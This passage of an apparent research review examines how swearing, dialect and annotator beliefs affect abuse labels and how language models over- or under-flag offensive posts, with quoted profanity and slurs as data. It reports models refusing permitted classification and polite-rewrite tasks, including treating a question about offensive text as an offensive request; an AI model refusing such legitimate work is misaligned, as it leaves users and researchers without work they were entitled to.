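| damn | 81% |
| fucking | 71% |
| shit | 66% |
| fuck | 64% |
| ass | 60% |
| bitch | 37% |
| asshole | 10% |
| cunt | 0% |

The figures at the top and bottom of the table are based on few cases. The data contain only about seven uses of "cunt", for example. About a third of the uses of the most common words were abusive, so the word alone is a poor guide to whether a use is abusive.

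So many of OLID's tweets are offensive that it is a poor source for estimating how often swearing is abusive in general. In *Investigating the role of swear words in abusive language detection tasks*, Pamungkas, Basile and Patti (2022) applied the same guidelines to 1,000 tweets from another collection of vulgar tweets and judged 796 of the swear words not abusive. Crowdworkers had already sorted the swear words in that collection by function. Of roughly 127 that the crowdworkers thought expressed aggression, the new annotators judged 61 not abusive. One of those 61 was in "My bullshit radar is on full force today", which has no target.

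These shares depend on a narrow definition of abuse and on the judgments of three annotators, all of them the researchers themselves and speakers of English as a second language. Two of them agreed on 86% of the OLID words. Cohen's kappa was 0.71 according to the 2020 paper, but only 0.52 on the later tweets. Very short tweets with too little context caused many of the disagreements.

Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, tested whether seeing the conversation around a tweet changes how people label it. They took 8,018 tweets that replied to other tweets and paid crowdworkers to label each one after reading the earlier part of the conversation. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the same tweets without the conversation. The workers called 18% of the tweets abusive when they saw them alone and 10% when they saw the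 conversation. One of the tweets, "I'm fucking hanging up now", was a joke in reply to someone who was about to ring a colleague and ask whether they were "fucking handling" an email, but on its own it looks like a furious end to a phone call.

Context also weakened the link between swearing and the abusive label. Menini and colleagues measured this link with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when two yes-or-no properties are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. Phi was 0.77 when annotators saw tweets alone and 0.39 when they saw them in context. So people also rely heavily on swear words when they have little other information. In most datasets, the gold labels come from annotators who saw one post at a time. A model that relied on swear words in the same way would match those labels, so researchers would have trouble noticing the problem.

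Longer conversations had a larger effect. The number of abusive labels fell by 42% when workers saw one earlier tweet and by 56% when they saw six or more. The sample may not be typical, though, because the team could retrieve only 39% of the abusive tweets in the original dataset, compared with 55% of the others. Some of the missing ones had probably been deleted or belonged to suspended accounts, and workers might have judged more of those abusive even after seeing the context. An earlier and much smaller experiment on 250 Wikipedia comments, which Menini and colleagues discuss, found that context increased perceived toxicity instead.

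### Who objects to swearing

People also disagree about swearing because they have different values. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts contained swearing but no hostility, such as "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt". Another five expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, and the last five were in African American English (AAE).

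Annotators who placed more value on tradition rated the swearing as more offensive (r = 0.25), as did conservatives (r = 0.17) and people who believed there was a correct way to use English (r = 0.11). Race and gender had no significant association with these ratings. The correlations are modest, since even traditionalism is associated with only about 6% of the variation in ratings, and five posts are a small sample of profanity.

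However, conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (r = −0.37), and racist beliefs were more strongly associated with lower ratings (r = −0.51). One of these posts was "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", a clear case of implicit hate. A more conservative annotator pool would therefore tend to rate benign profanity as more offensive and implicit hate as less offensive. A model's measured accuracy on both could rise or fall just because of who supplied the gold labels.

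SBIC's annotators were 82% White and 4% Black, and all lived in the United States or Canada. Many published datasets don't describe their annotators' beliefs, so researchers usually can't correct for the makeup of the annotator pool afterwards.

### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

In the Davidson 2017 dataset, the "offensive" label correlates with the probability that a tweet is in African American English (AAE) (r = 0.42). Sap, Card and colleagues found a similar correlation (r = 0.35) for the "abusive" label in the dataset from Founta and colleagues. They also trained a small neural classifier on the Davidson tweets. Among test tweets with the gold label "neither", it marked 46% of those in AAE as offensive and 9% of those in White-aligned English. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* reports bias in the same direction for classifiers trained on each of five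 Twitter datasets.

Dialect and swearing are hard to separate in these results. The tool that estimated dialect relies on vocabulary, and its AAE markers include "ass" and "n*ggas", which are also on lists of swear words. In the AAE sentence "I saw his ass yesterday", "his ass" just means "him". Keyword sampling makes the separation harder, because an AAE tweet could enter the Davidson dataset only if it contained a Hatebase term. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) examine grammar and vocabulary as separate possible sources of the bias against AAE.

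A comparison by Sap, Card and colleagues suggests that vocabulary strongly affects whether a classifier labels a tweet offensive. On a large collection of ordinary tweets, their classifier gave the offensive label an average probability of 39% for tweets in African American English (AAE) and 19% for those in White-aligned English. On tweets from people who had stated their race, the averages were 20% for African American writers and 14% for White writers. Many African Americans don't always write in AAE, so the gap should be smaller in the second comparison if the classifier is reacting to words rather than to something else about the writers. The team acknowledges that these comparisons assume tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average.

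An experiment in the same paper provides the best evidence that annotators themselves contribute to the gap. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and some were asked to think about the author's likely race. All three groups saw the same AAE tweets.

| Information given to workers | "Yes, could offend anyone" | "Yes, offends me" |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
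| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered ratings on the first question, but only information about race did so on the second. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, about a quarter of the "yes" answers about potential offence disappeared without any change to the text.

*Annotators with Attitudes* found no significant difference in how offensive Black and White annotators rated AAE posts, although Sap and colleagues had expected Black annotators to be more tolerant. Ratings did differ with annotators' beliefs, but people often overstate these differences. For example, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* repeats the summary in *Annotators with Attitudes* that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic. In the study with 641 people,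 those annotators rated AAE posts as slightly more *racist* (r = 0.09), but not more offensive. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, the association between racist beliefs and ratings of offensiveness narrowly missed statistical significance. The second study's results for conservatives were firmer, as they rated AAE posts, some of which contained swearing, as both more offensive and more racist.

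Conservatives also gave much higher racism ratings to AAE posts containing "n*gga", a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Pamungkas and colleagues judged this word harmless in 84% of uses. Annotators usually know nothing about the author, so they have to guess whether a slur is friendly or hostile. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) examines the same problem in the language of gender-queer people.

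Khalid, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Suum Cuique*, tried to use a community's own language as the standard for what is taboo. For each of five communities, including African Americans, South Asians and Native Americans, they trained a classifier to recognise comments from associated Reddit forums. They reasoned that communities discourage speech they find taboo, so a post that closely resembles a community's everyday language is unlikely to be taboo there. Of the Davidson tweets with the gold label "offensive", 30% closely resembled the language of the African American forums, compared with 2% to 5% for each of the other four communities. In a small user study, community members disagreed with the existing labels in most cases.

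The 30% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A dataset with many African American authors would produce a high percentage for any label, including "not offensive", and a cruel insult in AAE would also resemble the community's language. The user study is more direct evidence that the labels are wrong by the community's standard. The study's result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that Black and White annotators rate AAE alike, because Khalid and colleagues focused on posts that were especially typical of a community, and a person's race only roughly indicates which communities they know.

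### Which annotators language models agree with

If annotators differ, a model's labels may be closer to some groups' labels than to others'. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, using 219,359 ratings from five datasets, including SBIC and the data from *Annotators with Attitudes*. They asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small commercial models, the same questions that the human annotators had answered. The correlation between the models' ratings and the average human rating ranged from 0.47 to 0.85 across the datasets. In three of the datasets, the models were closer to the consensus than a typical annotator was to the other annotators.

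They then averaged the ratings of each demographic group separately. Earlier studies, each using a single dataset, had disagreed about which groups models resembled. One found that models agreed most with White people and women, another found no such effect for women in the same data, and a third found the closest match with Asian Americans. Across the five datasets, only the gap between White and Black annotators was consistent. These are the correlations for GPT-4o mini:

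| Dataset | Black annotators | White annotators |
|---|---|---|
| *Annotators with Attitudes* | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| SBIC | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Part of the gap could be a statistical effect of group size. An average of several ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so it usually correlates better with other variables. SBIC had three annotators per post, and only 4% of its annotator pool was Black, so the "average" for Black annotators is usually one person's rating, while the White average often combines two or three.

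A second analysis avoids this problem by comparing the model's rating with each individual annotator's. They matched exactly about 60% of the time. With other factors held constant, the odds of a match were about 11% lower for Black annotators than for White ones, which would lower a 60% chance to about 57%. Gender, ethnicity and dataset together explained very little of the variation (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means no explanatory power). Adding the difficulty of the post, the annotator's sensitivity, agreement within groups and the rating itself raised the pseudo-R² to 0.213.

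Two of those added factors are relevant to label defaults. The models were more likely to match annotators who found a post more offensive than its other raters did, and more likely to match high ratings. Both results suggest that the models were about as strict as the stricter human annotators. Alipour and colleagues also mention that the models tended to rate texts as offensive overall, which would make them better match any group whose members happened to be sensitive or to receive clearly offensive posts.

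The scores of purpose-built classifiers can also match some annotators' ratings more closely than others'. In a pilot test, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

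### When the speaker changes and the message does not

Comparing a model's labels with those of different groups shows whose labels it matches, but not whether it treats speakers equally. To test this, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Who Speaks Matters*, asked four models to classify 3,000 sentences, 600 of them hateful, as hateful or not. They then repeated the test with information about the speaker. In one version, they put a phrase such as "The Jamaican person said" before each sentence. In the other, Llama 3 8B rewrote the sentence in the dialect of one of five groups: African American, British, Indian, Jamaican or Singaporean. The table gives the share of labels that changed, from the least to the most affected group.

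| Model | Ethnicity stated | Rewritten in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12–24% | 12–15% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3–4% | 9–13% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10–13% | 20–23% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 8–11% |

The results for stated ethnicity are easier to interpret than those for dialect, because the sentence itself stayed the same. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B rarely changed their labels, so the larger and newer models were fairly robust in 2024. Labels also changed for groups that are not marginalised. In the dialect rewrites, British English changed GPT-4 Turbo's labels more often than African American English did. However, models were more likely to change a label from harmless to "hateful" with African American or Jamaican markers than with the others.

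The dialect results probably overstate the models' inconsistency because the rewriting sometimes changed the meaning. One hateful sentence about wanting to shoot children became, in "British" English, a suggestion that a good bashing would sort them out. That is still violent, but labeling it differently isn't clearly a mistake. Llama also refused 372 of the 15,000 rewrites and returned an apology, for which "not hateful" is the right label. If all the refusals came from the 600 hateful sentences, they would make up 12% of the 3,000 rewrites of those sentences, enough to account for many of the changes from hateful to not hateful.

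### Model error or a different standard

If a model labels the post about mosquito bites offensive and the gold label is "not offensive", the model may have made an error by relying on the word "fucking" and ignoring the rest of the sentence. Or it may be applying a stricter standard that some people share. The post is offensive under OLID's rule, and traditionalist annotators would probably rate it as more offensive than others would. A model could also label a harmless AAE tweet "not offensive" when annotators had labelled it offensive because they didn't understand the dialect. Scoring would count that as under-assignment.

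Individual annotators' votes would help to distinguish model error from reasonable disagreement, but most datasets are scored only on the final label. If a model departs from that label mainly where annotators split two to one, its output may simply match a reasonable minority view. If it often flags posts that every annotator passed, error is more likely. The annotators need to include people who know the author's dialect, because otherwise they may all misread a reclaimed slur and agree on the wrong label.

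Researchers can also give the model the same written definition that the annotators used. If the two then agree, they were probably using different standards before. In Yue's test on Reddit posts, for example, the over-assignment disappeared once the question matched the gold labels. If their labels still differ, error is more likely.

Someone who objects to all swearing should object to it equally in AAE and in White-aligned English. Testing properly whether people do so would require pairs of sentences written by people who speak both dialects, with other speakers confirming that the meaning and the amount of swearing match. The machine-written pairs from Malik and colleagues don't meet that requirement.

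Researchers should give the model and the annotators the same conversation. A model that flags "I'm fucking hanging up now" without context may well agree with people who see only that sentence. If it still flags the sentence when given the joke that came before, but people given the same joke do not, it has probably misinterpreted the exchange.

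## Model labels on collections of real posts

The most direct way to look for a label default is to give models posts that people have already labelled. Dönmez and colleagues tested sixteen models this way, mostly from 2023, ranging from Meta's open model OPT-IML 1.3B, which has 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model), to GPT-4. The test used 4,347 SBIC posts and 182 posts from a separate collection of microaggressions, which are subtler slights. It excluded posts that annotators had marked "maybe offensive".

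Each model judged every post as offensive or not under three prompts. One required only "yes" or "no", one also required a brief explanation, and one required the answer to begin with "Yes, because" or "No, because".

### Opposite defaults on the same posts

The table gives results for eleven of the models on the 4,347 posts, averaged over the three prompts. The last column gives prediction bias (recall divided by precision, minus one), calculated from the published figures for each prompt.

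| Model | Offensive posts labelled correctly | Harmless posts labelled correctly | Prediction bias for "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 19% | 88% | −74% |
| OPT-IML 1.3B | 21% | 83% | −74% |
| Vicuna-7B | 21% | 88% | −69% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 53% | 68% | −33% |
| Mistral 7B | 59% | 86% | −30% |
| OPT-IML 30B | 67% | 71% | −17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84% | 80% | +1% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 83% | +3% |
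| Falcon-7B | 84% | 23% | +39% |
| Falcon-40B | 88% | 13% | +50% |
| Vicuna-33B | 92% | 15% | +57% |

Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, labeled about 17% of the posts offensive, and the larger Vicuna-33B labeled about 87% offensive. The human figure was 55%. A social scientist who used either model to measure the tone of a forum would get a badly wrong answer, too low with the 7B model and too high with the 33B model.

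The larger Vicuna wasn't much better at telling the posts apart. Its d′ ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for the smaller one and about 2.2 for GPT-4. So the two Vicunas differed mostly in their threshold. Only the GPT models combined good separation with a prediction bias near zero, but Dönmez and colleagues warn that these models may have been trained on SBIC posts, which would inflate their scores.

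A default can also depend on the prompt. This table shows the share of offensive posts that each model found.

| Model | "Yes" or "no" only | With an explanation | "Yes, because" or "No, because" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1% | 2% | 60% |
| Vicuna-13B | 36% | 29% | 91% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 2% | 0.1% | 55% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 8% | 78% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 57% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 90% | 89% |

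Vicuna-13B gave the offensive label too rarely when the prompt asked for an explanation (a prediction bias of −64%) and too often when the prompt supplied the word "because" (+49%). The share of harmless posts it labelled correctly fell from 91% with the first prompt to 28% with the second. Vicuna-7B's average of 21% in the earlier table is also misleading, because the model found almost no offensive posts with two of the prompts and most of them with the third. Some models erred in the same direction with every prompt. Both Falcon models and Vicuna-33B gave the offensive label too often, and OPT-IML 1.3B gave it too rarely.

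The models defaulted to much the same labels on the microaggressions. Vicuna-33B correctly labelled 91% of the offensive posts but only 12% of the harmless ones, while OPT-IML 1.3B identified only 6% of the offensive ones. GPT-4 identified 81%, down from 89% on the main set. It may be worse at detecting subtler offence, but the drop amounts to only about eight of the 95 offensive posts.

### Replies that are not labels

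Databricks's three Dolly models often answered both "yes" and "no". Llama 2-Chat 13B refused many times, repeated the post or the prompt in about 10% of its replies, and sometimes objected that the post was hypothetical. One reply carried on the conversation, beginning "Yes, I do play basketball". A script that looks only for "yes" would record that reply as "offensive".

Refusals also depended on the prompt. Falcon-40B refused about 10% of the time with some wordings and never with others. Llama 2-Chat 70B gave no usable label in about one in six replies to the plain yes-or-no prompt, according to a calculation from its precision and recall. Its figure of 8% in the table above is therefore only partly due to a lenient threshold.

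Dönmez and colleagues think many of Llama 2-Chat 13B's refusals occurred because the model treated a question about offensive text as an offensive request. In their example, the model refused to answer on the grounds that the question "contains profanity and is offensive", which a human reader would take to mean that the text is offensive.

The GPT models almost never gave invalid replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on one post, which included a request for "just the content of the tweet". The model treated the request as part of its instructions and replied that no content had been provided. GPT-4 did not label a joke about a Black man walking into a bar, because the post stopped before the punchline. Dönmez and colleagues agree with that response.

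### Posts with and without profanity

To see whether profanity affected the labels, Dönmez and colleagues pooled the two sets and used a word list to find 1,522 posts with profanity. From the remaining posts they picked out 1,043 that contained words associated with stereotypes of social groups, which left 1,964 with neither. They then compared how often each model and the human annotators labeled posts in each of these three categories offensive.

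OPT-IML 1.3B gave the offensive label almost only to posts with profanity. The Falcon models labelled nearly every profane post offensive when they gave a usable answer. Both GPT models had the best overall scores but still labelled profane posts offensive much more often than the annotators did. The Dolly models, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-33B showed little difference between posts with and without profanity, which is a shortcoming because people did see a difference.

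GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and OPT-IML 30B all labeled fewer posts with stereotype words as offensive than people did. A model that labels posts offensive only when they contain profanity will miss posts such as one in SBIC, a joke that relies on the execution of gay men in Saudi Arabia and contains no swear word.

These comparisons need some care, because people also call profane posts offensive more often than other posts. Suppose 80% of profane posts and 40% of the rest are offensive by their gold labels. A perfect model would flag 80% and 40%, and someone who saw only those two numbers might accuse it of relying on swear words. Only the gap between the model's share and the human share is evidence of over-reliance. If the model flags 90% of the profane posts, at least 10 in every 100 must be false positives, and only 20 in every 100 are harmless, so it wrongly flags at least half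 of the harmless ones. In general, if a model flags a share f of the posts and people flag a share h, then:

false positive rate ≥ (f − h) / (1 − h)

This is only a lower limit, because a model that flagged exactly 80% might still have flagged the wrong posts. A better test takes only the posts that people judged harmless and compares the error rate for those with and without offensive words.

### Errors on harmless comments

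Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, made this comparison using comments that annotators had not labelled toxic, offensive or hateful. The comments came from Civil Comments, SBIC and the hate speech dataset IsHate. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to sort them by whether they contained an insult, slur or swear word, then asked the larger GPT-4o whether each comment was toxic. The percentages below come from the published counts.

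| Dataset | Harmless comments with offensive terms | False positive rate with terms | False positive rate without terms | Share of all false positives without terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 4,264 of 17,869 | 73% | 8% | 26% |
| SBIC | 6,462 of 29,919 | 36% | 7% | 42% |
| Civil Comments | 1,381 of 30,000 | 49% | 6% | 70% |

GPT-4o was five to nine times as likely to flag a harmless comment if it contained an offensive term. But about half of its false positives contained no such term, and Wang and colleagues conclude that offensive words can't fully explain the errors. The two findings are compatible because most harmless comments contain no offensive terms. On Civil Comments, fewer than 5% contain one, so even a low error rate on the rest produces most of the false positives.

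The share of false positives without offensive terms, about half overall, ranged from 26% on IsHate to 70% on Civil Comments. When GPT-4o instead rated toxicity from 1 to 5 and only a 4 or 5 counted as a flag, the share fell to 15% on IsHate, 32% on SBIC and 52% on Civil Comments, or about a quarter across the three datasets. Most of GPT-4o's more confident false positives were therefore comments with offensive terms.

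Wang and colleagues then ran eleven models from 2023 and 2024 on the Civil Comments sample: three versions of GPT, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, and six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. All eleven had a higher false positive rate on comments with offensive terms than on comments without them. The commercial models produced fewer false positives than the open ones, and larger models generally produced fewer than smaller ones.

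Swearing alone may not explain the gap. The sorted terms included insults such as "stupid" and "idiot", and calling someone an idiot is less benign than cursing at a late train. A Civil Comments post counts as harmless even if four in ten raters called it toxic, and posts with insults are probably closer to that cutoff than posts without them, so part of the difference in error rates may reflect how borderline the comments were. The 73% on IsHate is especially doubtful because the dataset's gold labels mark hate speech, while the prompt was about toxicity.

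Using GPT-4o mini to sort the comments could also widen the gap. If the two models learned to treat similar words as offensive, the small one would tend to put the comments that the large one flags into the "offensive terms" group. Wang and colleagues first tried a profanity filter and the Hatebase word list, but found them less accurate. Having people sort even a few hundred comments would help show whether the choice of sorting model affected the gap.

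### What models imagine around a short comment

Some of the false positives without offensive terms are strange. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled "Yes you are." as toxic. Wang and colleagues first asked GPT models to explain such labels, but got stock answers. The explanation for "Can you read?" was that the question was probably meant to belittle someone's understanding.

They suspected that models fill in missing context in a way that makes a comment look worse. To study this, they gave each model harmless comments of fewer than ten words, with no offensive terms, and asked who had most likely written each one and in what situation. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, attributed "Silence would suit you better" to someone in a heated debate on an online forum.

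The next step was to measure which topics the imagined scenes added. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The team used one to score how close each topic, such as politics, was to the scene and to the original comment:

relevance gap = similarity(topic, scene) − similarity(topic, comment)

A topic's amplification index is the share of comments with a positive gap minus the share with a negative gap. If 70% of the scenes are closer to politics than their comments are, and 30% are further away, the index for politics is 0.4. The team calculated the index separately for comments that the model had wrongly called toxic and for comments it had correctly called non-toxic, then subtracted the second from the first. If the index for politics were 0.4 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, the difference would be 0.3, which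 would mean that the model adds politics mainly when it wrongly calls a comment toxic.

In the three models tested (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B), debate, conspiracy and politics had some of the largest differences, while racial topics had much smaller ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the largest differences on the three leading topics, even though it produced fewer false positives overall.

This is suggestive at best. Wang and colleagues took 17 of their 25 topics from the scenes for false positives, so those topics were likely to score higher in those scenes. They also acknowledge that a scene written after the label may not reflect how the model reached that label. The label could even influence the scene, because a model that already classifies "Silence would suit you better" as hostile will naturally generate an argument.

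They therefore also changed the context directly, by putting a phrase such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented:" before each of 5,000 harmless Civil Comments posts. The table shows how often the models then rated a post 4 or 5 for toxicity.

| Speaker and topic in the added phrase | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone, on "something" | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
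| A colleague, on the workplace | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| A politician, on politics | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| A Democrat, on politics | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| A Republican, on politics | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

The comments were identical in every row, so the added phrase must have caused the differences, apart from any randomness in the models' answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the largest effect, flagging 107 of the 5,000 comments when the speaker was a Republican and 49 when the speaker was "someone". Most of the other effects were tiny. GPT-4 Turbo's flags rose from 30 to 43 with the politician. At the same cutoff, GPT-4o had flagged 17.5% of harmless Civil Comments posts with offensive terms and 0.9% of those without, so false positives are associated far more strongly with offensive terms than with these topics.

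The phrases change the speaker as well as the topic, so the result for the politician may reflect how models treat politicians as much as how they treat politics. GPT-4 Turbo's flags rose less than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, both in number and in proportion, so the test doesn't support the idea that more advanced models have stronger topic biases.

### Refusals to rewrite profane posts

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, by Im, Yuan and Färber, also looks at whether swearing in offensive posts makes models refuse to rewrite them politely. Refusing is a mistake here, because the user wants the offence removed. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, judged which replies were refusals and which posts contained swear words. It agreed with the human consensus on 87% of a sample of 200 replies. The researchers also counted a reply as a refusal if it rewrote the post but added a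 moral lecture.

Among the posts that models refused to rewrite, swearing appeared in about 50% of those from the Davidson 2017 dataset, about 60% of those from ParaDetox (a dataset built for this kind of rewriting), and about 20% of those from HateXplain. Im and colleagues conclude from these figures that swear words contribute less to refusals than a post's overall toxicity does.

The figures don't show that. They give the share of refused posts that contain swearing, while the effect of swearing depends on the share of swearing posts that models refuse. By Bayes' rule, the two are related as follows:

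refusal rate for swearing posts = (share of refused posts with swearing × overall refusal rate) / share of all posts with swearing

Suppose a model refuses 100 of 1,000 posts, and 50 of those 100 contain swearing. Whether the model refuses posts with swearing more often than other posts depends on how many of the 1,000 contain swearing.

| Posts with swearing, out of 1,000 | Refusal rate with swearing | Refusal rate without swearing |
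|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25% | 6% |
| 500 | 10% | 10% |
| 800 | 6% | 25% |

The same 50% could mean that swearing quadruples the refusal rate, has no effect on it, or cuts it to a quarter. The low figure for HateXplain is just as ambiguous. If 10% of its posts contained swearing, a 20% share among refused posts would mean models refused posts with swearing at twice the average rate.

For each social group, Im and colleagues divided the group's share of the refused posts by its share of the whole dataset. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 0.81 for gender and sex, so models refused posts about nationality and religion more often than average and posts about gender and sex less often. The same calculation for swear words would show whether models refuse posts containing profanity more often than average.

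For most models and datasets, refused posts had higher toxicity scores than the dataset average. The scores came from a version of Detoxify, and classifiers like this often react to swearing. A high score may therefore partly reflect a post's swear words, so the scores may not fully separate toxicity from profanity as explanations for the refusals.

For Spanish, the paper draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of statistic. More than 30% of the Spanish posts that Qwen2.5 7B refused contained swearing, the highest share among the five other languages tested. The paper concludes that oversensitivity to swear words largely causes the Spanish refusals. That may be true, but the Spanish dataset might simply contain more swearing.

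One result shows that a post's wording matters, not only its message. When another model translated HateXplain posts into Chinese before GPT-4o mini rewrote them, refusals fell from 11.8% to 1.1%. The translation may have softened the posts, or GPT-4o mini's safety training may be weaker in Chinese, but neither explanation is specific to swearing.

### Tests from 2026

Current models still default to certain labels and still wrongly flag some comments that contain no offensive words. There is less evidence about the effect of swearing, because none of the 2026 tests discussed here compares error rates on harmless posts with and without swearing.

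Yue's test on Civil Comments gives the clearest view of the models' defaults. On a sample of 60,668 comments, the two Claude models flagged roughly three to four times as many as the crowd did. Haiku flagged 65% of the comments the crowd had called toxic and 19% of the rest, while Sonnet flagged 75% and 23%. These rates are much less lopsided than those of Vicuna-33B or Falcon.

Errors of this kind affect comparisons as well as totals. Yue ranked news sites by how toxic their comment sections were. The crowd's labels put 74 pairs of sites in a clear order, and Haiku's labels reversed the order of 16 of those pairs.

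Haiku was more likely to flag comments that contained "you", even when no rater had voted toxic or reported an insult or anything similar. It flagged 8% of these comments when "you" did not appear and 43% when it appeared four or more times. This fits the odd examples from Wang and colleagues, such as "Yes you are." and "Can you read?". It may also explain some of their results on topics, because a comment that addresses someone is easy to imagine as part of a debate. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you", so the word itself causes at least part of the effect.

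The nearest evidence on profanity is in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility in online discussions about AI. Its toxicity detector, built on a small model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, wrongly flagged 32 of 654 posts that people had judged harmless, or about 5%. Of these, 13 criticised AI products or companies with profanity or strong words, 9 disagreed with the other side without insulting anyone, and 3 reported harassment by the other side. The remaining 7 were jokes, satire, quotations or remarks the writers made about themselves.

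So harsh language about a company can still lead a recent model to flag a post that attacks no person, but most of the false positives had some other cause. As with the refusals, the 13 posts can't give an error rate for swearing, because the study doesn't report how many of the 654 harmless posts contained strong words. The category is also broader than profanity, as it could include a post that calls Google "a shameless corporation". On a more general sample from AI forums, the detector flagged 3.1% of posts and people flagged 1.8%, a prediction bias of about +70%.

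Models from 2026 also miss some toxic posts. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) tested ten models on readers' replies to fact-checks. GPT-6 Astra had the best F1 for toxic replies, 0.81. On average, though, the ten models found only 36% of the toxic replies that agreed with the fact-check, such as one that endorses a correction while abusing the person corrected. That average includes two simple classifiers that found almost none, so the six large language models probably found a little over 40%. There were only 67 such replies, but the pattern makes sense if models treat agreement as a sign of good will.

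Models do very badly on slurs, which are a separate case from swearing. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the community that the slur targets. The annotators thought the use was reclaimed, meaning friendly or proud, in about 59% of the posts. The models had to decide whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. They were older models, and the general-purpose ones included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

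Cohen's kappa between the models and the annotators' majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was lowest for the slur against Black people, where nearly every model scored below zero. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than any model given only the basic task description. WildGuard, a guard model, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory use as harmful, so its labels were almost no help in telling the two apart.

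WildGuard's developers built it mainly to check conversations between people and chatbots, so its results on social media posts don't fairly measure its general quality, but they are a warning to anyone who wants to moderate a forum with it. The annotators also had an advantage because they were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, which removes much of the doubt about a slur. A moderator who sees only the post doesn't know whether the author belongs to the group, and would sometimes be right to be suspicious.

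## Experiments that add, mask or isolate profanity

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o flagged harmless comments more often if they contained offensive terms, but such comments may differ from others in other ways too. A counterfactual edit avoids this problem. The researcher changes one thing in a sentence and gives the model both versions. If a model calls "The train is late again" harmless and "The fucking train is late again" hateful, the topic can't explain the difference, because only the swear word changed.

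Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, show how misleading it can be to compare results on different sentences. In September 2026 they ran four models from Chinese developers on HateCheck, the set of short test sentences. One, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. This gap is not good evidence of a strong bias, because 8 of the 13 errors on Black people were on sentences with reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

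Wang and Song therefore used 96 harmless templates that exist in identical form for seven groups. For each template they calculated:

excess error = error on this group − average error on the other six groups

Averaged over the templates, GLM's excess error rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). At least half of the apparent bias came from differences between the sentences.

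The same subtraction works for a sentence with and without a swear word, as long as the edit doesn't change the correct label. This is hard to guarantee with profanity, because the offensive word may be what makes a sentence hateful.

### Test sentences with hateful and harmless swearing

HateCheck tests profanity in both hateful and harmless sentences. It has 140 hateful sentences such as "These [group] should shut the f*ck up once and for all", and 100 harmless ones such as "Sh*t, I forgot my keys". It tests slurs separately, with 144 hateful sentences, 81 that use reclaimed slurs and 30 that use innocent words that look like slurs. Röttger and colleagues deliberately avoided sentences that combine a slur with a swear word.

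The gold labels are much more reliable than those of most datasets. Five trained annotators judged every sentence, and their agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Röttger and colleagues dropped any sentence on which fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label.

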